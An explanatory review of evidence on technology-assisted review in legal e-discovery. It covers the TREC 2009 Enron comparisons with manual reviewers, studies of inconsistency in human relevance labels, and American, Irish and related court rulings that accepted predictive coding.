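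Responsive labels were much less reliable than non-responsive ones. The Topic Authorities reversed 28.8% of the responsive labels, compared with 2.6% of the non-responsive ones. On one request, about prepay transactions (a type of financial deal), they reversed 60%.

Grossman and Cormack sampled these reversals, taking up to 50 for each request and type of label. One of them read each document and decided whether it was clearly responsive, clearly non-responsive or arguable. They considered the Topic Authority's decision clearly right in nearly 90% of cases, clearly wrong in about 5% and arguable in about 5%, though they had expected most of the documents to be arguable.

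Some of the mistakes are obvious once someone points them out. One first-pass reviewer took the figurative phrase "rip it to shreds" literally and decided that the email containing it was about destroying documents. Another marked a message about baseball as responsive to a request about football. In an arguable case, a document discussed deleting spare copies of a credit list, which might or might not count as destroying evidence.

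Reviewers sometimes disagree with their own earlier labels, which is further evidence of error. Maura Grossman, who had been the Topic Authority for the request about destroying documents, re-read ten documents on which Gordon Cormack had questioned her decision. Without seeing any of the earlier labels, she confirmed five decisions, reversed three and called two arguable. These were unusually hard cases, but other experts are inconsistent too. In a later test, one expert's overlap with himself ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. Barnett and Godjevac cite a study of medical coders, who translate doctors' notes into billing codes. The coders agreed with one another 47% of the time and with themselves only 64% of the time.

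### The case for differences of opinion

Barnett and Godjevac think relevance is a matter of degree, and that reviewers, who must answer yes or no, each draw the line in a different place. Two of their groups fit this description very well. One marked 6,570 units responsive. The other marked 3,288, and the first had also marked all but 60 of those. The two groups seem to have had similar ideas about which documents were most relevant but differed on how many to include.

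The number of groups that marked each unit also supports the idea that some documents are harder than others. Suppose each unit had a right answer and every group made random mistakes at the same rate. An average agreement of 75% would require an error rate of about 15%, and the groups would then have split four to three on about 7% of the units. They actually split that way on 19%, and they were also unanimous more often than expected. Mistakes spread evenly over all the documents can't explain this pattern. But a hard document may still have a right answer, like a T that is only slightly taller than it is wide.

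Differences in how readily reviewers marked documents responsive don't explain the Verizon results either. Team A marked about two and a half times as many documents as the original lawyers. If Team A had only been readier to mark documents responsive, it should have included nearly all of the 488 that the lawyers had marked, but it missed 250 of them. The two groups must have understood the request differently, made many mistakes, or both.

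Lawyers can also have good reasons to define responsiveness differently. Roitblat and colleagues quote the Topic Authorities for TREC's 2008 Legal Track, who said that lawyers interpret it more or less broadly depending on the opponent, the risk of handing a document over and how much they know about the case at the time. The Topic Authorities thought this made it very hard to establish a standard and impossible to automate review completely. Roitblat and colleagues reply that such choices follow from the documents and the situation, so software can learn to imitate them.

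Grossman and Cormack's evidence is strong on the narrower question of whether reviewers followed the guidelines they were given. At TREC 2009, the Topic Authority had already settled many differences of opinion by writing those guidelines, and an error meant a departure from them. Two senior lawyers might have written different ones. The research teams also had more reason to appeal against clearly wrong labels than against borderline ones, where they might lose. Grossman and Cormack estimate that only 0.45% of all the labelled documents were arguable, but they didn't look for arguable documents among the unappealed labels or the failed appeals.

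They were also judging a process they had helped to run. Both coordinated the Legal Track, and Cormack had taken part in the 2009 tests. They say they were not at arm's length, and they published the documents so others could check their judgments.

The two explanations are compatible. When reviewers work from detailed guidelines, most labels that an expert reverses are probably mistakes, but two groups given only a request and a few hours of training may also be looking for different things.

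### Using human labels as a standard

If most disagreement is error, a correct set of labels exists and it is worth paying for more careful review to get closer to it. Even a few mistakes in the labels used as the standard can make good software score poorly. Suppose a collection of 100,000 documents contains 1,000 responsive ones, and the reviewer who sets the standard misses 20% of those and wrongly marks 1% of the others as responsive. The standard then marks 1,790 documents as responsive, 800 correctly and 990 wrongly. A program that selected exactly the 1,000 responsive documents would score 80% precision but only 45% recall (800 out of 1,790).

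Cormack and Grossman therefore treat a human label as evidence about a document instead of as the truth. They assume that each document is either relevant or not, and that a reviewer's "yes" makes it more likely to be relevant without proving it. Several reviewers can then do better than one. If three people each label a document correctly with a probability of 90%, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with a probability of

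0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972.

Taking the majority view of three reviewers is expensive, because a second person has to read every document and a third has to read those on which the first two disagree. With raw agreement of 75%, a collection of 100,000 documents would need 125,000 extra readings, which would cost $100,000 at 80 cents each. The method also corrects only independent mistakes, so if all three reviewers misunderstand the request in the same way, the majority will be wrong.

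If much of the disagreement is opinion, a majority vote only measures which opinion is most common. The labels of the lawyer responsible for the case are then a better standard. A party could test its software against those labels and report how closely a second lawyer agrees with them. If the two lawyers have an overlap of 0.50, a program that reaches the same overlap with the first lawyer has matched the second. An opponent could still object that both lawyers read the request too narrowly.

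Correcting a standard through an appeals process like TREC's takes less work than reviewing everything again, because the expert re-reads only the documents whose labels someone disputes. In 2009, that was 2,976 of 49,285 documents. The process can't correct mistakes that nobody appeals, but it gave researchers a more careful standard for comparing people with software than a single first-pass review.

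## 2009 to 2020: technology-assisted review tested against reading everything

The corrected labels from TREC's 2009 Legal Track let researchers score people and software on the same requests, against the same standard. Grossman and Cormack (2011) did this for five requests in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*. The technology-assisted reviews had an average F1 of 80%. Grossman and Cormack estimated that TREC's first-pass reviewers would have averaged 36% if they had read the whole collection.

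Judges later cited the article when they accepted technology-assisted review. The gap in F1 is large, but it comes mostly from differences in precision. The article also covers only two of the eleven teams that took part.

### The 2009 exercise

*Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*, by Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, explains how the test worked. The documents were emails from about 150 employees of Enron, the failed energy company, which had given them to a federal regulator. After removing duplicates, the organisers had 569,034 messages with 278,757 attachments.

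The seven document requests accompanied a mock complaint in a securities fraud class action. One request covered documents about whether the company would meet its financial forecasts, and another covered fantasy football and gambling on football. Each team took on one to four requests and could question the senior lawyer acting as Topic Authority for up to ten hours on each. The team then had to classify every message in the collection.

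Nobody could check half a million messages for each request, so the organisers sampled. They sorted the messages into groups by which teams had selected them. With four teams there were 16 groups, from messages that all four had selected to messages that none had. The organisers drew random messages from every group, but relatively few from the huge group that no team had selected. For the request about prepay transactions, that group held 562,971 messages and the organisers sampled 1,927 of them, so each sampled message represented about 292 messages in the estimates.

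First-pass reviewers labelled the samples in batches of about 500 documents. Two review firms supplied reviewers for three of the requests, and 48 volunteers, mostly law students, handled the other four. The teams then saw the labels and gave the Topic Authority written reasons for each appeal.

### Two ways of reading 2% of the documents

Grossman and Cormack looked at the results from H5, a San Francisco company that specialises in searching legal documents, and from the University of Waterloo, where Cormack worked.

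H5 took on one request, about destroying or keeping documents. Its staff first defined in detail what was responsive, and used more than half of their ten hours with the Topic Authority. They then wrote many narrow queries, partly with automated help. Each might match only a few documents, but nearly all of those would be responsive, and together the queries would find most of the responsive documents. H5 tested the queries on samples, corrected them and retested them.

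H5 still searched by words, as in the STAIRS study, but put far more work into finding out which words people had used. Its staff read 20,000 documents over seven to eight weeks, though H5 declined to say how many hours this took. A year earlier, it had used the same approach on 6.9 million documents from tobacco companies and achieved 62.4% recall and 81.0% precision after reading only 7,992 of them.

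Waterloo used machine learning on four requests. The team first searched for responsive documents and labelled about 12,500 of the results, at an average of 22 seconds each. They used these labels to train a program, originally developed to filter spam, to estimate how likely each document was to be responsive. They then read the highest-scoring documents they had not yet seen, about 50,000 in all, at three seconds each. They occasionally went back to searching when they had learned something new about a request. Finally, they used the scores to estimate how many documents to hand over for the highest F1, the measure TREC had asked teams to maximise.

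This work took 118 hours, or about 30 hours per request. At 50 documents an hour, reading the whole collection once would take nearly 17,000 hours. Waterloo read between 4,369 and 34,446 documents per request. The average across the five requests that Waterloo and H5 handled was 15,521 documents, or 1.9% of the collection.

### Estimating the manual review

No first-pass reviewer had read the entire collection, so Grossman and Cormack had to estimate the results of a full manual review. They scored the reviewers' labels from before the appeals against the final labels, weighting each sampled message by the number of messages it represented, as TREC did when scoring the teams.

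In the table, the first figure in each pair is the technology-assisted result and the second is the estimate for manual review. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Request | Team / manual reviewers | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | Waterloo / students | 77.8% / 75.6% | 91.2% / 5.0%* | 84.0% / 9.5%* |
| Transactions under accounting rule FAS 140 | Waterloo / students | 67.3% / 79.9% | 88.4% / 26.7%* | 76.4% / 40.0%* |
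| Financial forecasts | Waterloo / professionals | 86.5% / 25.2%* | 69.2% / 12.5%* | 76.9% / 16.7%* |
| Destroying documents | H5 / professionals | 76.2% / 36.9%* | 84.4% / 25.5%* | 80.1% / 30.2%* |
| Football | Waterloo / professionals | 76.1% / 79.0% | 90.7% / 89.0% | 82.8% / 83.7% |
| Average | | 76.7% / 59.3% | 84.7% / 31.7%* | 80.0% / 36.0%* |

To test for significance, Grossman and Cormack resampled the data 100 times and measured how much the differences varied. If the two methods were equal, the differences marked with an asterisk would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. None of the other differences came close to significance.

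Technology-assisted review had clearly higher precision and F1 than manual review on four of the five requests, but clearly higher recall on only two. On the FAS 140 request, manual review's recall was 12.6 percentage points higher, though that difference could be due to chance. Average recall was 76.7% for technology-assisted review and 59.3% for manual review, but this difference wasn't statistically significant either.

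Grossman and Cormack conclude that technology-assisted review can achieve at least the same recall as manual review, but the recall estimates are too uncertain to establish this for every request. Hedin and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 48.2% to 100% for Waterloo's recall on prepay transactions. A comparison this imprecise could easily miss a real difference in either direction.

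Manual review of prepay transactions had a precision of only 5.0% because richness was 0.3%, and at that level even a fairly low rate of false alarms greatly reduces precision. Hedin and colleagues estimate that only 1,524 messages in the collection were responsive. If the reviewers found 75.6% of them, or about 1,150, precision of 5.0% means that they would have selected about 23,000 messages in total, nearly 22,000 of them wrongly. But there were more than 567,000 non-responsive messages, so the reviewers would have mislabelled only 3.9% of those.

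The 22,000 wrong selections are also largely extrapolated from a sample. Each sampled message that no team had selected represented 292 messages, so about 75 mistaken labels in that part of the sample would account for all 22,000. The reviewers did make mistakes, but the estimate assumes that they would have kept making them at the same rate through half a million messages.

### The manual reviewers

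The first-pass reviewers worked under somewhat unusual conditions. The students were volunteers who typically read one batch of about 500 documents, and the review firms donated their services. Inexperience doesn't easily explain the results, since the students' estimated recall was over 75% on both of their requests, while the professionals' was 25.2% and 36.9% on two of their three.

Grossman and Cormack's article prompted William Webber, an information-retrieval researcher, to examine the evidence again in his paper *Re-examining the Effectiveness of Manual Review*. *How accurate can manual review be?* (Durusau, 2011) quotes Webber's account of how he came to write it. Webber found that individual reviewers varied widely, which Grossman and Cormack's averages do not show.

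In an extreme example from Hedin and colleagues, one reviewer on the prepay request marked 64% of a batch as responsive, compared with an average of 9% in the other batches. The organisers suspected that this reviewer had been looking for documents responsive to any of the seven requests, and they left the batch out of the scoring.

This variation matters because a law firm can supervise its reviewers. If a few people make most of the mistakes, a senior lawyer who checks samples of everyone's work can identify those reviewers, retrain them and have someone else re-read their documents. Checking helps much less if mistakes are spread evenly. If a senior lawyer had re-read a random 15% of the documents for the forecasts request, the top of the usual range, and corrected every mistake, recall would have risen from 25.2% to 36.4%, still far below Waterloo's 86.5%. Webber's finding therefore makes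 the 2011 estimates a poor guide to a well-managed review, though it doesn't show that ordinary quality control would have closed the gap.

Grossman and Cormack argue that the test favored manual review. The samples had a higher proportion of relevant documents than the full collection, and research on visual search shows that people miss more targets when targets are rare. A reviewer going through the entire collection would also have been more bored and tired. The manual reviewers also had better instructions. For the FAS 140 request, their guidelines listed the relevant transactions and companies, while the teams had to work these out.

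The point about instructions is weaker than it sounds, because the teams had already received much of the same guidance. Hedin and colleagues say the guidelines were largely a compilation of what the Topic Authorities had told the teams. Both the teams and the reviewers could ask the Topic Authority about documents that puzzled them, but the teams had weeks to refine their understanding of a request.

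To see what kinds of mistakes the professional reviewers had made, Grossman and Cormack read 211 documents that the reviewers had rejected on the football and document-destruction requests. The team and the Topic Authority had both called each document responsive. Grossman and Cormack judged 137 of the rejections (65%) to be plain errors. One of those errors was rejecting an email that asked a colleague to pay $80 in fantasy football dues.

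Another 67 documents (31%) depended on how the Topic Authority read the request. For example, an automatic warning that a mailbox was nearly full counted as responsive to the request about destroying documents because it included an instruction to delete unwanted items. A reviewer who had not read the guidelines carefully could reasonably have disagreed. Only 7 documents (4%) were still arguable under the guidelines.

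By this count, better briefing might have prevented up to a third of these misses, but most were mistakes that any attentive reader should have avoided. However, the count relies on Grossman and Cormack's own judgment. The e-Discovery Team blog's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012) contrasts their emphasis on human error with work by Webber, Praveen Chandar and Ben Carterette, which suggests that judgments of relevance are inherently fuzzy. The blog calls the difficulty of measuring anything with such judgments the "fuzzy lens" problem.

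### Appeals that only the teams could make

On the five requests, Waterloo and H5 disagreed with the first-pass reviewers about 2,146 sampled documents. They appealed 1,726 of these disagreements (80%) and won 1,536 of the appeals (89%). Every successful appeal improved the team's score and counted as a mistake against the manual reviewers.

The appeals made a large difference to H5. Before them, H5 and the reviewers agreed on 57 of the 302 documents that either had marked responsive, an overlap of 0.19. H5 appealed 234 of the 240 disagreements and won 200, and its final F1 was 80.1%.

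If the Topic Authority was right, these appeals worked as intended. Grossman and Cormack's 2012 audit supported most of the reversals they checked, but it couldn't fully remove two weaknesses in the process. The Topic Authorities saw written arguments only from the appealing teams, because nobody argued for the reviewers. They had also already spent hours explaining the request to those teams.

Grossman was the Topic Authority for H5's request. Bruce Hedin, one of the track's coordinators, worked for H5, though he took no part in its entry and kept to the official channels of communication. These connections don't mean the decisions were wrong, but a more independent test would have had a lawyer judge the disputed documents without knowing who had selected them.

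Grossman and Cormack think the appeals process probably favoured the manual reviewers. The teams overlooked some of the reviewers' mistakes, and those mistakes became part of the standard. Where a team and the reviewers made the same mistake, nobody had a reason to appeal, which raised both sides' scores. Their argument is a fair answer to the charge that appeals automatically favoured the teams, but it doesn't address the possibility that a Topic Authority sided with a team too readily.

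Hedin and colleagues also found that teams that appealed more of their disagreements gained more, with a strong correlation (0.86). They point out that a team that understood the request well might both select the right documents and know which labels to appeal, so the correlation doesn't show that appealing by itself produced the high scores.

### The teams left out of the comparison

Grossman and Cormack chose H5 and Waterloo because they expected these two teams to provide the best evidence that technology-assisted review could beat manual review. They already knew that the two had the best results on all five requests. To allow for this, they applied the standard Bonferroni correction, multiplying each p-value by 11, the number of teams. The significant differences remained significant after this correction.

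The correction deals with the risk that the best of eleven teams was merely lucky. It doesn't make the best teams representative. Other teams submitted 12 sets of results for the same five requests, and Hedin and colleagues report all their scores. Here they are beside Grossman and Cormack's estimates for manual review:

| Request | Manual recall | Other teams' recall | Manual F1 | Other teams' F1 |
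|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | 75.6% | 16.7%, 20.4%, 48.9% | 9.5% | 13.7%, 31.5%, 29.9% |
| FAS 140 | 79.9% | 57.9% | 40.0% | 61.9% |
| Financial forecasts | 25.2% | 2.9%, 17.5%, 59.2% | 16.7% | 5.6%, 29.2%, 18.6% |
| Destroying documents | 36.9% | 19.8%, 30.5% | 30.2% | 18.3%, 12.3% |
| Football | 79.0% | 48.3%, 53.8%, 76.8% | 83.7% | 58.0%, 27.3%, 79.9% |

Half of these 12 results had a higher F1 than manual review, but only one had higher recall. Some teams made few appeals or none, so the reviewers' uncorrected mistakes may have lowered those teams' scores. Even so, a party that hired one of the other teams would probably have handed over fewer responsive documents than TREC's reviewers would have found.

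The 2.9% comes from a side experiment in which ZL Technologies, a software company, submitted one set of results from the full collection and another from only certain employees' files. Recall was 17.5% for the first set and 2.9% for the second.

Grossman and Cormack concluded only that technology-assisted review *can* do better than exhaustive manual review, and they added that not all technology-assisted reviews are equal. Two successful teams are enough to support that conclusion. But a lawyer choosing a vendor needs to know how a typical process performs, and the 2009 results for typical processes are much less encouraging.

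### How much of the work was human

Both technology-assisted reviews in the 2009 test relied on human judgment, so calling the test a contest between people and machines would be misleading. At Waterloo, software selected which documents people should read first, but people made the final decisions, and someone had read every document the team handed over. H5's software applied queries that its staff had designed and tested. In both cases, a small group of people who knew the request well read a carefully chosen part of the collection, whereas a larger group would have read everything in the manual review.

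Grossman and Cormack write that neither process involved the "naïve application of technology absent human judgment". Their phrase "technology-assisted" is therefore accurate, but the role of human judgment makes it difficult to tell how much of the improvement came from the software. Waterloo's team might have labelled documents more accurately than TREC's reviewers even without a ranking program.

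TREC also ran a task in 2009 that allowed much less human involvement. The organisers gave four research groups, including Waterloo, hundreds or thousands of existing labels for each of ten requests. The groups' programs had to find the responsive documents among 6.9 million scanned pages and files from the tobacco industry. The best of the ten entries had an average F1 of 0.21, although one program reached 0.57 on a single request.

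The two tasks differed too much to compare directly. The tobacco collection contained scanning errors, the training labels and the final labels came from different people, and there were no appeals. But the low scores are a reason not to assume that the software would have done as well in the Enron test without people who could search, read and ask questions.

Talking to the Topic Authority may have helped as well. Teams that spent more time in these conversations tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.42, but the 95% confidence interval ran from just below zero to 0.73, so Hedin and colleagues couldn't establish that the relationship was real. The Topic Authorities thought the quality of the conversations mattered more than their length.

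### An archivist checks his own work

The 2009 comparison used students and contract reviewers, and the appeals made it hard to separate the standard for judging relevance from the teams being judged. In their 2017 study, subtitled "Roger and Me", Cormack and Grossman compared technology-assisted review with the work of one expert.

Roger Christman, a senior archivist for the state of Virginia, had read and classified 401,960 emails from former governor Tim Kaine's administration so that the state could publish those that counted as open records. At 50 emails an hour, this would have taken about four years of full-time work.

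More than two years later, Christman re-read 2,798 of the emails without seeing his earlier labels. His second judgment differed from his first on 901 of them. He then judged those 901 a third time, again without seeing his previous labels, and Cormack and Grossman treated this last judgment as correct. The sample was stratified, drawing more heavily on some groups of emails than others, so the disagreement rate of about a third can't be assumed to hold for the whole collection.

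Cormack and Grossman simulated a technology-assisted review of the same emails. They used continuous active learning (CAL), in which a program repeatedly selects the documents most likely to be relevant and learns from the labels a reviewer gives them. Whenever the program selected an email, the simulation used the label Christman had given it in his original review, even if that label was wrong. The program stopped once relevant documents had become sufficiently rare.

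They concluded that Christman could have achieved the same recall and better precision while reading substantially fewer emails. Unlike TREC's manual reviewers, he was an expert doing his real job, and he judged both methods.

Cormack and Grossman ran a second simulation with the 567,528 TREC documents and 49 requests that Voorhees had used in her study of assessors. They used the labels from one of the two new assessors as the reviewer's answers and measured the results against the original assessor's labels. Technology-assisted review had higher recall and precision than either new assessor alone.

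A program trained on a person's mistakes can do better than that person. Part of the explanation is Cormack and Grossman's distinction between finding a document and recognising it. If a program shows a reviewer 95% of the relevant documents and the reviewer recognises 80% of those, the review finds 76%. Reading everything would have found 80%, so the software loses a little recall here by not showing the reviewer every document.

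Cormack and Grossman therefore also tested a form of quality control. The program treated its higher-ranked documents as relevant and the later ones as not relevant. When the reviewer disagreed, a second judgment decided. In our example, suppose that the program ranks all the relevant documents it finds above its dividing line, and that a second reviewer also recognises 80%, making independent mistakes. The two reviewers would then recognise

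0.80 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 96%

of the relevant documents shown to them. Overall recall would be 0.95 × 0.96, or about 91%, compared with 80% for one person reading the entire collection. The second reviewer would need to read only the documents on which the program and the first reviewer disagreed.

Grossman concludes in *Selected publications* that when a program disagrees with a reviewer, the program may have found a relevant document the reviewer missed.

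The Christman test has its own limits. Christman gave the original labels while reading the full collection, and he might have answered differently if a program had shown him the most relevant emails first. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that the order of documents and the proportion that are relevant can affect people's judgments. Christman's third reading also covered only emails on which he had disagreed with himself. If he had misunderstood a category in the same way both times, his mistake became part of the standard. His second opinion was also less independent than another archivist's would have been.

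### Humans against the machines

Robert Keeling and colleagues disputed the case against manual review in *Humans Against the Machines* (2020), arguing that lawyers were the better reviewers. Grossman and Cormack rejected that conclusion in a published reply.

Lawyers who distrust the software can cite the 2009 data, in which nearly all of the 12 other sets of results had lower recall than manual review. Grossman and Cormack can cite the forecasts and document-destruction requests from the same data, where professional reviewers would have missed most of the responsive documents and a technology-assisted team found more than three-quarters. The data can't be used to rank people and software working alone, because people took part in every review.

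A stronger test would use a well-supervised manual team and several ordinary technology-assisted teams on the same request. Senior lawyers would judge documents from both kinds of team without knowing where they came from. But technology-assisted review doesn't have to outperform manual review to be worthwhile. On the football request, Waterloo's results were about as good as the estimate for manual review, and its team had read 4.1% of the documents.

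## 2012 to 2018: courts accept technology-assisted review

Grossman and Cormack's 2011 article gave lawyers a reason to use the software, but many wanted a judge's approval first. In October 2011, Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge at the federal court in Manhattan, wrote in a trade magazine that he knew of no reported ruling on its use. Until there was one, he wrote, lawyers would have to take his article as a sign of approval. In February 2012, he issued a ruling approving the software's use.

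By 2015, American courts routinely let a party use technology-assisted review on its own documents but almost never forced a party to use it. They disagreed about whether a party using it had to show its opponent the documents used to train the program.

### Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe

Five women sued the advertising company Publicis and its American public relations subsidiary, MSL, claiming that women there received lower pay and fewer promotions than men. The two sides had agreed on whose emails to search, about three million in all, and MSL wanted to use predictive coding. Peck (2012) approved the plan in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, apparently the first judicial opinion to accept its use.

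Peck approved only part of what MSL asked for. MSL had wanted to read and hand over only the 40,000 highest-ranked emails, about 1.3% of the collection, at a cost of $5 each. Peck called this a "pig in a poke" because nobody could tell how many important emails lay below the cut-off until the program had ranked them.

Under the plan he accepted, MSL's senior lawyers labelled a random sample of 2,399 emails, plus emails they had found by keyword, including 4,000 from keywords the plaintiffs suggested. The program started learning from these labelled examples, called the seed set, and scored every email from 0 to 100. In each round, the lawyers labelled at least 500 of the program's suggestions and fed their corrections back. There were to be seven rounds, or fewer if a round changed the number of emails predicted relevant by less than 5% and turned up no new "hot" emails.

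The lawyers would then read another 2,399 emails, drawn at random from those the program had rejected. Finally, before handing over any emails, they would read every one the program had predicted to be relevant. The plaintiffs could see every unprivileged email that the lawyers labelled during training and testing, including the irrelevant ones, and could dispute the labels.

Peck gave five reasons for his decision: the parties' agreement, the number of emails, the software's superiority to the alternatives, the need to keep costs proportionate, and MSL's openness. The plaintiffs had agreed to predictive coding only in principle. Their own consultant called his firm "big proponents" of it, but the plaintiffs objected to MSL's version throughout.

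Peck relied on research to support his view that the software was superior. He quoted Grossman and Cormack's conclusion that their data had refuted the "myth" that manual review is the most effective method, and their finding that people had to read 1.9% of the documents. He also cited Roitblat and colleagues' Verizon study, and the STAIRS study on the weakness of keywords. In the case before him, the keyword "training" alone matched 165,208 emails.

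These studies support Peck's doubts about manual review and keywords better than they support MSL's plan. Grossman and Cormack compared manual reviewers with the two most successful of eleven teams, neither of which used MSL's program. Roitblat and colleagues measured agreement with an earlier review, but they declined to call that review's labels correct. Peck did repeat Grossman and Cormack's warning that technology-assisted reviews vary in quality.

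### The plaintiffs' objections

The plaintiffs asked Andrew Carter, the district judge on the case, to overturn the decision. Their lawyers argued in *Plaintiffs' Rule 72(a) Objection to the Magistrate's February 8, 2012 Discovery Rulings* (2012) that Peck had accepted a new technology without evidence. Consultants for both sides had spoken at the hearings, but nobody had put them under oath or examined their qualifications. The lawyers said this breached Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires expert testimony to be reliable.

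The plaintiffs also complained that the plan set no standard for success. MSL's side had admitted that there was "no science" to the 5% stopping rule. The plaintiffs' lawyers asked whether the search would have passed or failed if 20 of the 2,399 rejected emails in the final sample turned out to be relevant.

Twenty in 2,399 is only 0.83%, but across nearly three million rejected emails that rate would mean about 25,000 relevant ones missed. Recall would be about 62% if MSL had found 40,000 relevant emails, and about 29% if it had found 10,000. The plaintiffs were therefore right to worry about the rate. But the calculation also supports Peck's reply that nobody could sensibly set an acceptable number of misses before knowing how many relevant emails the search would find. He also wanted to know what kind of emails were missed, since one "hot" email might justify retraining the program and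 several repetitive ones might not.

Peck answered that Rule 702 governs evidence at trial, and that whether a jury may see an email depends on the email itself, regardless of how the lawyers found it. This addressed the legal point, but Peck still had to judge the software's reliability from published studies and unsworn statements by consultants.

The plaintiffs had reason to want stronger guarantees, because in a discrimination case the employer holds nearly all the documents and employees have little chance of discovering what a search has missed. MSL's promise to show the plaintiffs its irrelevant emails gave them some protection.

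In April 2012, Carter upheld Peck's decision. He wrote that every method carries risks and that manual review is "prone to human error", according to *Judge Peck's Predictive Coding Decision in Da Silva Moore OK'd* (Koblentz, 2012). A legal memo, *Judge Carter Adopts Magistrate Judge Peck's Order* (2012), described the ruling as cautious and procedural. Carter could overturn Peck's decision only for a clear error or a mistake of law, so his ruling was not a finding that the software worked.

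The plaintiffs also tried to have Peck removed from the case, according to the *Archive* (2012) of an e-discovery law blog. They had pointed out in their objections that he and MSL's lawyers appeared on the same conference panel about predictive coding shortly before his February ruling. At an early hearing, Peck had joked that MSL's lawyer must have thought he had died and gone to heaven when the case came to Peck. Peck refused to step aside.

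### Permission becomes routine

Both sides in *Da Silva Moore* had accepted the software in principle. Two months later, in *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation*, a Virginia state judge allowed the defendants to use it over the other side's objection. *Technology-Assisted Review* (Burns and Morton, 2014), a survey of the early cases, reports the estimates the defendants gave the judge. Manually reviewing the more than two million documents would take 20,000 hours, cost $2 million and find 60% of the relevant ones. Keyword searches would find 20%, and predictive coding at least 75%.

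The 60% and 20% figures are very close to the averages from the 2011 article and the STAIRS study, but neither source could be used to predict what would happen with these documents. The plaintiffs replied that they were entitled to all the relevant documents, not 75%. The judge let the defendants go ahead but allowed the plaintiffs to object later if the results looked incomplete.

In March 2015, *Predictive Coding a.k.a. Computer Assisted Review a.k.a. Technology Assisted Review (TAR)* (Peck, 2015) called it "black letter law", meaning settled law, that courts will let a party use technology-assisted review if it wants to. The case was *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, between two mining companies that had both agreed to use the method. Peck cited a 2014 Tax Court decision, *Dynamo Holdings*, in which the court rejected the tax authorities' claim that predictive coding was unproven. The Tax Court added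 that judges didn't tell parties whether a paralegal or a senior lawyer should read their paper documents, and that choosing between people and computers was a similar matter.

Peck also wrote that it was wrong to hold technology-assisted review to a higher standard than keywords or manual review. He worried that doing so would discourage parties from using the software. If opponents could demand proof from a party that used it, but not from one that hired contract lawyers, the arguments in court might cost more than the software saved.

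A party could still lose the right to use the method by agreeing to something else. In *Progressive v. Delaney* (2014), the insurer Progressive had agreed to search by keyword and have people read the results, but later wanted to use predictive coding on those results instead. The judge, Peggy Leen, thought predictive coding far more accurate than human review, but she held the company to its agreement. Progressive was unwilling to start again and run the software on the whole collection.

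Four days later, a Tennessee judge allowed much the same change of plan in *Bridgestone v. IBM*, letting Bridgestone "switch horses in midstream". Leen's decision is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the software, but it shows that a party should settle its method before signing an agreement about searching.

### The party that holds the documents chooses

Requesting parties soon tried to use the same research against opponents who preferred other methods. In the *Biomet* litigation over hip implants, the company had used keywords to narrow a collection of 19.5 million documents, then applied predictive coding to what was left. The plaintiffs said the keywords had tainted the process and wanted Biomet to start again without them. Burns and Morton quote the judge's answer that predictive coding might well find more. The judge added that testing this would cost Biomet a million dollars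 or more, and that its search already satisfied the rules.

Biomet had already spent over $1 million on its review, and so had the defendants in *Kleen Products*, another case in which the requesting side failed to force a change. Peck noted in 2015 that a court might decide differently if nobody had spent anything yet. He ruled on that issue in *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), another employment discrimination case, in which the plaintiff wanted the city to use technology-assisted review and the city preferred keywords.

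Peck agreed with her that technology-assisted review was generally the better tool, but he refused to make the city use it. He held that the city's search had to be reasonable and proportionate, and that the city could choose how to achieve that. He thought refusing to use the software might one day be unreasonable, but it wasn't yet.

These decisions rely on a principle from the Sedona Conference, a legal research group whose guidelines American judges often follow. Under this principle, the party responding to a request is best placed to choose how to search its own files. That party usually does know its files best, but it has less interest than its opponent in finding damaging documents, so the principle can also protect a poor method. An opponent who suspects a poor method has to show that the results are inadequate.

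Judges could still press parties to use predictive coding. In *EORHB v. HOA Holdings* (2012), a Delaware judge told both sides to use it, although neither had asked to. He later let the plaintiffs review by hand because they had too few documents for the software to save money. In *Chevron v. Donziger* (2013), a law firm objected that a demand for its documents was too burdensome. The judge asked whether predictive coding could reduce the work, but the firm mentioned it only in a footnote. He inferred that a full answer wouldn't have helped the firm's case, and rejected the objection.

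### Showing the training documents

A program trained on a wrong label can repeat the mistake on thousands of similar documents, so requesting parties wanted to see the seed set, including the documents marked as irrelevant. At a hearing in 2011, Peck had told MSL that it would have to share these documents, and MSL volunteered to do so.

Other judges disagreed about whether they could order a party to disclose its seed set. In *Federal Housing Finance Agency v. HSBC*, Judge Denise Cote required full access to the seed set, except for privileged documents. The *Biomet* judge found no rule that let him do the same. The plaintiffs already had the relevant documents from Biomet's seed set and only wanted to know which of the documents they had received came from it. He called Biomet's refusal troubling and urged the company to reconsider, but didn't order it to identify them.

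Parties who refuse have two main arguments. The first is that irrelevant documents fall outside discovery, so an opponent has no right to them. The second is that the choice of examples may reveal how their lawyers see the case, and American law protects such preparation as "work product".

In *Bridgestone*, the company had offered to share its seed set, and the parties later told the judge that some documents marked non-responsive were responsive. Sharing the seed set gives an opponent a chance to catch such errors before the program learns too much from them.

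By 2015, Peck considered seed sets less important, because a program that uses continuous active learning depends much less on its starting examples. He suggested other checks, such as estimating recall at the end, looking for gaps in what the party had handed over, and sampling the documents it had left out.

These checks can catch a badly trained program, but they also depend on someone's labels. If a party's lawyers read a request too narrowly, they will train and test the program on that reading. The program could score 90% recall and still miss a whole category of documents the opponent had asked for. To notice this, the opponent has to see some of the documents the lawyers labeled non-responsive, though these needn't come from the seed set.

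Rio Tinto and Vale agreed that each side would disclose the non-privileged documents in its control set, a random sample that a lawyer labels to measure the program's accuracy. Judge Peck therefore didn't have to decide whether they must share their seed sets too.

### Ireland, England and Australia

Courts abroad reached similar conclusions, partly by quoting one another's decisions. In *Irish Bank Resolution Corporation v. Quinn* (2015), the Irish High Court allowed predictive coding after hearing expert evidence about the American research. The court found that, for large collections, the method was at least as accurate as manual review and probably more accurate.

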